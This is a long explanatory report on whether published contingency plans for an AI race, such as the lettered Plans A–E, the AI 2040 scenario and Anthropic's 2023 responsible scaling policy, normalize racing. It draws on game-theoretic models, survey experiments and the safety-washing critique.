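# The argument that contingency plans for reckless AI development normalize racing

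## What the contingency plans are and what the objection claims

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are trying to build it. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None has a dependable method of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Many AI safety researchers therefore want governments to agree to slow or stop this development. Some also publish plans for what to do if there is no agreement.

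In this report, a contingency plan is a published plan for reducing AI risk in a low-coordination world, where companies and states keep competing to build more capable AI and have no binding agreement to slow or stop. Critics object that such plans normalize the race, meaning that they change whether people take racing to be common or acceptable, whatever those people privately think of it. The dispute dates back to at least 2023 and intensified in the last months of 2026.

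Most people who write these plans work at small nonprofits. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote *AI 2040* with five co-authors. This July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project recommends a slowdown and also describes the race branches. The essayist Scott Alexander worked on it too, and later defended a contingency plan under his own name. Halt advocates, on the other side, hold that development of superintelligence should stop, by law, by treaty or by each developer's own choice. Prominent halt advocates include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark. A critic of the race may ask for a unilateral pause, in which one developer or country stops without waiting for others. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a conditional form, in which the developer resumes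 training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

The two camps share more goals than the tone of their quarrel suggests. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander names a mutual pause that includes governments as his first choice. He and his critics disagree about what a person who wants coordination should say and do while there is none.

### Why anyone plans for a race

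The plainest reason is that coordination may fail. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. It does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone for the sake of safety. A researcher who shares that view, and who doubts that a treaty will arrive in time, may conclude that some of the useful work left is work inside the race. This was once the ordinary opinion. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 the AI safety community gave a global pause slim chances and thought it should prepare for a race. Then the public reaction to ChatGPT raised hopes of a pause. (SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the position he attacks.)

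Another reason is that coordination comes in degrees. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by political will, which is how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept for the sake of safety. With strong political will, the world might secure a ten-year delay, while with very little, a few employees might still get some computing power for safety experiments. On this view, preparing only for strong political will would be a mistake, because measures suited to a treaty are of little use to those few employees.

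There is also a case for writing plans down at length, whichever world they assume. In *Plan A*, a list of further work published the day after *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen (2026) complains that most proposals for handling advanced AI stay abstract. Difficulties or contradictions in a plan may go unnoticed until someone works through it step by step. The AI Futures Project compares its own exercise to US military scenarios for a war over Taiwan and to the work of pandemic-preparedness offices.

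The objection starts from a difference between pandemics and AI races. A health agency can publish its pandemic plans without making an outbreak more likely, but a plan for an AI race may reach the engineers, executives and officials whose choices decide whether the race continues.

### What the letters mean

Contingency plans are labeled with letters, but which letter refers to which plan has changed over time. The table compares Greenblatt's post of October 2025, *AI 2040* and Alexander's essay of October 2026. The *AI 2040* column follows the list of the scenario's alternatives in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A "lead" is the amount of time a developer or country is ahead of its nearest competitor, and "burning the lead" means using that time for safety work instead of further capability gains.

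| Letter | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work | The US and China make a deal to slow down | Any effort towards a global pause, including the scenario's A and S |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years | The US fights China's AI effort, for instance by sabotage, to buy time | Falls under his C |
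| C | A leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work | The leader burns its lead | Safety-minded leading companies pause together, burn their joint lead and release at the last moment |
| D | A small team does what it can inside a company with minimal interest | The race to superintelligence simply goes on | Falls partly under his C |
| S | No such plan | Shut it all down | Falls under his A |

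Greenblatt also has a Plan E, for a company where almost nobody works on the risk. The main work left in that case is to raise political will, so the last of his contingency plans is close to advocacy.

Plan D is the easiest plan to misunderstand. Greenblatt uses the name for a list of tasks for a few worried people in a careless company, while *AI 2040* uses it for the careless race itself. A reader who applied the *AI 2040* meaning to Greenblatt's post would think he was recommending a race.

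Critics attack Plan C the most. In this plan, a leading, safety-minded developer stays ahead and uses up that lead before building superintelligence. Greenblatt's version assumes the company already has a lead. Alexander adds that the plan works better if the safety-minded companies are further ahead and have better alignment teams. This matters for the objection because it gives those companies a reason to develop AI faster now and safety researchers a reason to join them.

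### The four claims

The argument that contingency plans normalize racing consists of four claims, which its advocates often run together.

1. A published plan for a race changes what people count as acceptable, so that racing draws less blame.
2. It lends frontier developers safety credibility, the trust a developer gains from regulators, recruits and the public because safety researchers work with it or plan around it.
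3. It leads other companies and states to expect a race, and so to join it.
4. The chance of coordination lost in these ways outweighs the safety that the plan adds.

A plan author can grant everything up to the last claim and still publish, in the belief that the harm is real but small.

Whether racing seems acceptable depends more on what people think others approve of than on what they privately believe. An engineer may think the race is insane and still take part if people she respects treat it as a given and plan around it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, describes a similar effect among researchers. People who sincerely want to make a race safer often share a community with people who have talked themselves into racing for status, and conformity makes them reluctant to support a halt publicly. This is one observer's impression of how researchers are influenced by the people around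 them, and it does not establish that any published plan had this effect.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes closer to making this charge against a particular text. He compares Alexander's Plan C with a jingoistic post by a technology entrepreneur. He finds Plan C wise and careful and the post domineering, but he thinks both serve to argue that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. If he is right, Plan C gives respectable reasons for conduct that the cruder post would discredit. Unlike an open race, however, Plan C includes a halt at the brink to work on alignment. Whether the two are really the same therefore depends on whether a company with billions of dollars at stake would halt. The AI Futures Project, which does not oppose planning, does not expect the winner to slow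 down unilaterally.

Conditions also get dropped when a plan is summarized for the public. Mowshowitz predicted that most people who came across *AI 2040* would never read it and would reduce it to a few sentences. Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report on the scenario, opened with a prescription to "slow everything down". That summary still supported coordination. Shortening does more harm to a contingency plan, because headlines tend to drop clauses such as "if all attempts at a treaty fail".

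A reputation for safety helps AI companies recruit because talented people care where they work. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of short posts critical of Anthropic, Samin alleges that the company attracts recruits from the AI safety community by talking publicly in terms that appeal to them, much as OpenAI once attracted talent through its nonprofit structure. This supports the premise that a reputation for safety brings in staff, but because the allegation concerns the company's own statements, it doesn't show how much of that reputation comes from outsiders' plans. Alexander's version of Plan C is more closely tied to recruitment, since its requirements include good alignment teams at the leading companies.

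A government may deplore the race and still enter it because it expects its rival to enter and fears coming second. Tegmark made this argument in *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay against the proposal that Western democracies should scale up AI quickly to gain the upper hand. He wrote that if the West pursues that strategy, China is virtually guaranteed to do the same, and both sides are then virtually guaranteed to cut corners on safety. He was writing about a strategy that states carry out. A researcher's conditional plan would have the same effect only if officials read or heard of it and took it as a sign of what the other side will do. That is a lot to assume about a blog post, but less to assume about a plan that a frontier developer adopts as policy.

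The last claim is a comparison of sizes, and how people judge it depends a lot on their background views. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Anyone who agrees will give a lot of weight to even a small loss of political will.

### An author who saw the problem

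Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, also raised this worry about his own work in 2023. He had written in favour of two alignment plans that he thought promising and neglected. The first, which he took from Steven Byrnes, is for brain-like systems that learn from rewards. Developers would prompt the system to think about human flourishing, find the internal pattern this evokes, and connect it strongly to the part of the system that evaluates actions. The second is for agents built on language models. Developers would state the goals in ordinary language and put the agent's plans through internal and external review.

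In Herd's view, both plans have a low alignment tax, which is what developers give up by building a safe system instead of one built only for capability. If the tax is low enough, developers might accept it voluntarily, and humanity might survive without coordination. He was far from confident, and still put the chance of catastrophe at around half. He admitted that promising but untested plans are "an excuse for capabilities to progress at full speed ahead". He wrote that the result would be disastrous if people used the excuse and the plans fell short, and that this made him a little hesitant to publish.

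He published anyway. He thought it was important to be honest, especially within a community whose cooperation he wanted. He also thought that effective, cheap plans would reduce the need for coordination that might be difficult or impossible. And because each plan was the obvious one for a leading type of system, he saw a good chance that developers would try one of them regardless. He thought it better for critics to find the plans' flaws before that happened.

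Honesty and early criticism are good reasons to publish contingency plans even if the objection is sound. The claim that plans reduce the need for coordination is a weaker reason, because the benefit and the harm come from the same belief. A developer who thinks alignment takes few resources will feel less need for an agreement, which does no damage if the developer is right and a great deal if not. Herd conceded a risk and gave no example of anyone using a plan as an excuse. He asked for explicit attention to the trade-off, which it has mostly not received.

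### Two complaints that are different

Halt advocates often say that contingency plans would not work. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintains that AI researchers are "flying blind" and that it makes no difference whether good or bad people win the race, since everyone dies either way. A person can believe this without having any view on how plans affect norms. Soares's response to *AI 2040* shows that someone can doubt a plan will work and still hope it will help coordination. Mowshowitz reports that Soares doubted its Plan A would work as written, but called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen and thought that attempting it might produce the evidence to convince leaders to shut development down.

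The complaint about money is different again. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* divides the field into efforts to stop the race by international agreement and efforts to make superintelligence go well despite a race. It treats the two as compatible but argues that the second gets far more funding, so extra effort on the first may do more good even for people who place more hope in the second. This complaint would hold even if no plan had ever changed anyone's mind about racing, and donors can correct the imbalance by funding more advocacy, without plan authors having to keep quiet.

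### When publishing does net harm

The doubt about whether plans work does enter the argument at one place, the comparison in the fourth claim. A small formula makes this visible. It is this reference's own illustration, and none of the disputants uses it. Let

- *p* be the chance of coordination if nobody publishes the plan,
- *a* the chance of a good outcome with coordination,
- *c* the chance of a good outcome in a race with the plan,
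- *n* the chance of a good outcome in a race without it, and
- *d* the fall in *p* that publishing causes.

Without the plan, the chance of a good outcome is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*n*. With it, the chance is (*p* − *d*)*a* + (1 − *p* + *d*)*c*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves (1 − *p*)(*c* − *n*) − *d*(*a* − *c*): what the plan gains in worlds that would have raced anyway, less what it costs in worlds that would otherwise have coordinated. As long as coordination is the better outcome (*a* is greater than *c*), publishing does net harm when

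*d* > (1 − *p*)(*c* − *n*) / (*a* − *c*).

Two readers might both put the chance of coordination at 0.2. The optimist thinks alignment is fairly tractable and sets *a* = 0.9, *c* = 0.5 and *n* = 0.4. The break-even point is then 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.2, so publishing the plans would have to eliminate the chance of coordination entirely before it did as much harm as good.

The pessimist sets *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.05 and *n* = 0.04. A race is nearly hopeless on these numbers, and the plan improves the chances by only one percentage point. The break-even point is 0.8 × 0.01 / 0.55, or about 0.015, so losing about a fourteenth of the chance of coordination cancels the plan's benefit.

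The optimist and the pessimist could agree on how much plans normalize racing and still disagree about publishing them. If both accept that *d* is 0.05, publication raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.50 to 0.56 by the optimist's figures, but lowers it from about 0.15 to about 0.13 by the pessimist's. Much of the disagreement over norms is therefore likely to be an older disagreement about how hard alignment is, and evidence about norms alone would not settle it.

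The formula assumes that a race is equally dangerous whether or not people see it as normal, but normalizing a race may also speed it up and leave less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing would undermine the prospects of technical safety research, and Tegmark's point about cut corners suggests a similar effect. Either effect would lower *c*. If *c* fell from 0.5 to 0.45 in the optimist's case, the break-even point would drop from 0.2 to about 0.09. If it fell to 0.4, the plan would not help even in a race, and publishing it would be a mistake if doing so reduced coordination at all.

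## Warnings that talk of an AI race helps bring one about

The claim that a published plan leads others to expect a race, and so to join it, comes from an older complaint about speeches, headlines and strategy papers that describe AI as a contest one side will win. The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the academic version of this complaint in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of a race narrative from the risks of an actual race, such as cut corners on safety and governance, or a greater chance of conflict. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, and critics of racing still cite it.

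Talk of an AI race might do harm even if nobody is racing yet. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, describes one way this could happen, in which people who believe they are in a fierce competition come to see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them from research and development. The review adds that precautions and dialogue between research groups become less likely whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". In slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed a further worry about what happens if somebody wins.

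Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the research community to find other descriptions of the rush to powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration. The 2019 slides include some, such as a joint international project to develop advanced AI and a global agreement on sharing its benefits. This advice is awkward for anyone planning for a low-coordination world, because such a plan has to describe competition. An author can still put the cooperative path first, as *AI 2040* did by recommending a slowdown.

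The 2018 paper acknowledged that the race rhetoric reflected real changes: companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced ambitions for global leadership.

### A "fiction" about China

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had taken a harder line. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found the strong versions of the story almost only in the West. He did see a race, mostly between American companies, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

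Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of his co-authors, reviews the evidence about China. The country's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state project would need. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though with far less money. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Published plans and budgets are good evidence of priorities, but they cannot rule out a secret program or a change of mind.

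Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about this possible change of mind. He calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the US should avoid provoking it. The US has signaled its ambitions openly. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 the New York Times quoted President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

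Race talk also protects American AI companies from regulation, according to *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a 2025 chapter from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, because the companies' allies can present any demand for accountability as a threat to the national interest. Industry used this argument against a federal data protection law and against antitrust reforms in 2022. In AI Now's account, race talk has since also served to justify subsidies and direct public investment. Transformer cites the campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare found the same argument in the push for a moratorium on state AI laws.

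These episodes show that lobbyists find race talk useful. They are weaker evidence that it changed the outcome, since a company that dislikes a bill will oppose it with any argument available. Race talk has also hurt some of the firms that AI Now criticizes, by helping to justify the chip export restrictions that closed a large market to Nvidia.

There is even less evidence that American race talk changed Chinese conduct. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to China's July 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. Scholars it cites connect the lighter rules with the framing of AI as a security race. But the final rules kept security assessments and strict content controls, and the government had another reason to ease the rules because it wanted a domestic industry. Transformer also relays an anecdote from Samm Sacks of the think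 tank New America about a 2025 meeting in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the mechanism the critics describe, but it is one person's report about one document, and that document was official policy rather than a contingency plan. Race talk has not made diplomacy impossible, and Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence.

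Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles under President Biden: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. AI safety researchers often give the same ideas as reasons for caution, but officials concluded that the US had to get there first and tried to slow China by denying it advanced chips. The groups that appear to have influenced them include two think tanks, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. These ideas were forecasts about the technology, though, and nobody has shown that a contingency plan played any part.

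### When an expectation can start a race

Whether a prediction of racing can be self-fulfilling depends on what the competitors stand to gain. Suppose two states each choose once between holding back and racing. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states do best if both hold back, and each would race only for fear that the other will. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is above 2/3.

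A state that puts *q* at 0.7 therefore holds back, because its expected payoff is 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing. If some signal lowers its estimate to 0.6, racing is worth 2.6 and holding back only 2.4, so it races. Its rival, seeing this, has reason to race as well, which makes the signal correct even if it was wrong at first. Only a state close to the threshold is this sensitive, and an equal fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would not change a state's choice.

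Now suppose a state that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3*q* + 2, which is more than 4*q* for any possible *q*. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state races no matter what it expects of the other, so neither race talk nor reassurance affects its choice. Only a change in the payoffs, such as penalties imposed by a treaty, could stop the race.

The self-fulfilling prophecy thus requires each side to believe that racing alone would leave it worse off than mutual restraint, and that its rival believes the same. People who warn of the prophecy seldom state this premise. If one side expects a payoff of 5 from racing alone, more than from mutual restraint, it will race. The other side, knowing this, does better to race too, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0.

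The usual reason for thinking that racing alone yields less is the danger of losing control of the AI. Suppose a lone racer gets 5 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it does not. If it puts the chance of losing control above one in five, the average drops below 4 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. At two in five, the average is 3, the figure in the table. Two officials could therefore see different games in the same rivalry just because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

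Several works argue for something like the assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* presents the prisoner's dilemma as the racers' view and rejects it, arguing that they overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and concludes that a race raises the risk of both great-power war and losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Lawfare argues that a winner may not gain much, because rivals quickly copy AI knowledge and the competition has no end point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who disagree. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* treats AI as a decisive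 strategic technology that the free world must have first.

So race talk can do damage in two ways. Saying that China will race lowers *q*, though later evidence can correct that. Saying that the winner will take everything raises the payoff officials expect from racing alone, and if they believe it firmly enough, no evidence about China's intentions will persuade them not to race.

A contingency plan is meant to make a race safer, so unlike ordinary race talk, it can also change the expected payoff from racing. Suppose a plan persuades a state that its chance of losing control is 0.3 rather than 0.4. The payoff from racing alone is now 3.5, and the threshold for holding back rises from 2/3 to 0.8. A state that put *q* at 0.7 now races, though it has learned nothing new about its rival. This is Herd's worry about an excuse for full speed, and it can arise even if everyone reads the plan correctly.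 A plan can also have the opposite effect. Most contingency plans dwell on how badly a race could go, and a reader who concludes that the chance of losing control is 0.5 should hold back at any *q* above about 0.57.

Beliefs about a rival may also matter more at the start of a race than later. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites the atomic bomb, which the US built partly out of fear that Nazi Germany was building one. The US went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, despite remaining worries about a possible catastrophe.

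### What racers do with information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes a race and models how much safety the racers would give up. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, in which case it is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams do not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill counts for more than risk-taking.

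In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, it raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

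Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
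| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance of teams' capabilities never makes a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Between bitter rivals, open information is at least as dangerous as private information, but between milder ones it can be safer. Armstrong and colleagues call the result an information hazard, but they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and less enmity always lowers the risk in their model.

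None of this shows that publishing a plan is harmful. The information in the model is accurate and concerns capabilities, whereas race talk is mostly about intentions and may be false. The model also doesn't allow any team to decline to race. The model does help with two narrower matters.

The first is enmity, *e*, which rises if race talk persuades each side that the other's victory would be a catastrophe. In the table, with *μ* = 1 and no information, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to one half.

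The model also bears on Plan C. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, so at full enmity it spends exactly its lead on safety. A leader 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4. If exaggerated reports convinced it that the gap was only 0.1, it would choose 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 90%. The published model doesn't include a mistaken leader, but adding one is a small extension. It suggests that false alarms about a rival's progress could raise the risk of disaster even when the leading developer fully intends to spend its lead on safety.

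### Experiments on race messages

The games and models describe what would follow if beliefs changed. Few experiments have tested whether race talk changes those beliefs. In the most direct one, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Some respondents read one of three short messages about AI competition between the US and China, which argued for staying ahead, warned of the risks of an arms race, or appealed to common humanity. A control group read no message. All respondents then rated two statements, one supporting more investment in military AI and the other supporting cooperation with China.

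GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the messages had little effect, except for the warning about an arms race, which lowered agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read that warning were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. GovAI (2019) concluded that anyone communicating the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-offs between policies.

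These results are mild evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which hearing about a race makes people want to race. The message in favor of staying ahead had almost no effect on respondents' views, and the one that described the race as dangerous reduced support for racing. Contingency plans tend to resemble the second message. But the respondents read only a single paragraph, four years before ChatGPT's release, and few of them had any influence over AI policy.

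No experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the test by varying a message about a race with China and measuring support for regulation or speed. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the nearest recent work, a preregistered experiment on a representative US sample of 2,142 people. Those who read about AI's environmental benefits became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. So a short message can shift opinion on AI rules, at least on a subject where most people have not settled their views.

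Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, varied where a technology came from. In a pilot with 199 Americans, support for encouraging the use of an advanced technology averaged 3.5 if it was domestic and 2.6 if it belonged to a competitor country. The sample is small, and distrusting a rival's products is different from wanting to outrun the rival. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, uses social media analysis and experiments to examine the related idea that the same nationalist feeling drives both rejection of foreign AI and support for domestic AI.

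Polls cannot isolate the effect of race talk, but they show where opinion stands after years of it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June, and 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, while 22% called it not too important or not at all important. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might cede its lead to China. TIME reported a similar preference in 2024, when a poll of 1,040 Americans found overwhelming support for a middle course of developing AI with guardrails.

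If talk of an AI race has an effect, it probably works more through officials and their advisers than through the general public. Sacks told Transformer it was an "open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

### Evidence on perceived norms

The best evidence that a public statement can change what people think others accept comes from a different field. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples have a right to marry. In their first study, an experiment run before the decision, they gave more than 1,600 people an article saying either that the Court would probably rule in favor of same-sex marriage or that it would probably rule against it, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal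 a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that people who expected a favorable ruling gave higher estimates of public support.

The second study followed 1,063 people through five rounds of questions, from March 2015 until four weeks after the decision. Tankard and Paluck (2017) report in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* that respondents perceived more support for same-sex marriage among other Americans after the ruling, but their own attitudes did not change. The research group repeats the point in a Behavioral Scientist article, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, and says that changes in perceived norms after major rulings are sometimes dramatic.

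This is close to, but not exactly, what critics of contingency plans mean by normalizing. In the first study, personal attitudes also shifted toward greater support. The second had no comparison group, because the whole country experienced the ruling at once, so news coverage and public celebrations may explain part of the change.

The larger difficulty with the comparison is that a blogger lacks the Supreme Court's national authority. The Court's decision changed the law, while someone who writes a contingency plan has no power to permit anything and often says in the plan that the race is a mistake. Some readers may treat a respected safety researcher as an authority on what the field accepts, but the marriage studies do not measure that.

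The GovAI experiment tested messages and the marriage studies tested a ruling, but no study appears to have tested the publication of a contingency plan. To do so, a researcher would have to give AI engineers or legislative staff a plan, with its conditions intact for one group and removed for another, and then ask what they think their colleagues would accept. Until someone does, the marriage studies support worries about plans that powerful institutions adopt more than worries about essays. A frontier developer's official policy on when it will keep scaling has some of a ruling's authority, at least over the people who work there.

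## Company scaling policies of 2023 and the charge that they licensed further scaling

Some of today's best-known halt advocates once asked frontier developers to publish their plans. In December 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote up a challenge on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, although they disagreed with the approach, a version of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. They wanted Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs too. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had any plan, even a secret one.

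Bensinger and his colleagues wanted companies to write plans mainly because doing so forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place. The company can then spot contradictions and notice when new information undermines an assumption. Publishing the plan also lets the rest of the field debate it, and companies might even compete to have the sanest one. Bensinger and his colleagues accepted branching plans and vagueness about sensitive details, but they wanted more than a promise to be conscientious once AGI had arrived.

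Bensinger did not discuss whether a published plan could make the race look acceptable. Critics can consistently ask for a plan and later object to it, since they need something to criticize when a company is already trying to build AGI. Still, in 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares treated the companies' silence as the more pressing problem. Within a year Anthropic published a document that partly met their request, and other critics of the race complained that it made a halt harder to achieve.

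### The promise to pause

The document was a responsible scaling policy, an idea that came from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. "Scaling" here means making models more capable with more computing power or better algorithms. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that sets out what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. This is a contingency plan, because the developer acts without any agreement that binds its rivals. METR thought that good policies, widely adopted, would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described the policies as a first step.

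Anthropic (2023) adopted the first company scaling policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (for example, a chess program) | None |
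| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous knowledge, but too unreliably to be of much use; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs that it could replicate itself | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
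| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could scale faster than it could provide the safeguards for the next level.

For its policy to work, Anthropic needed to find out that a model was close to a threshold before the model crossed it. It measured growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It aimed to set its tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the real threshold, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that passed the trigger point just after one test could thus grow at most fourfold before the next, and would still be below the threshold. If a model passed the trigger point before the security measures were ready, Anthropic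 would stop training and investigate. It could resume only if the test turned out to be overcautious or once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic described its policy to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It had published the policy partly because it hoped to give policymakers and other companies useful inspiration.

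The promise had limits. The policy's stated goal was to enable the safe use of more capable models, not to prohibit them. Anthropic's board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic could also imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

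### Safety-washing and weak risk management

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused supporters of these policies of making it harder to halt AI development. In their account, many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI, and that carrying on meant a more than 10% chance of everyone dying. They also thought a stop was infeasible and feared that lawmakers would take them less seriously if they asked for one. So they argued loudly for scaling policies but spoke quietly, if at all, about stopping. As a result, Leahy and Alfour argued, outsiders concluded that most experts saw an acceptable way to continue.

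Leahy and Alfour reported that investors, politicians and others had repeatedly told them they were a minority even within AI safety. They complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position, and that ARC, METR's parent organization, had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They called this safety-washing, meaning that the policies gave continued scaling an unearned reputation for safety. They said the most conspicuous silence was that of Paul Christiano, the head of ARC.

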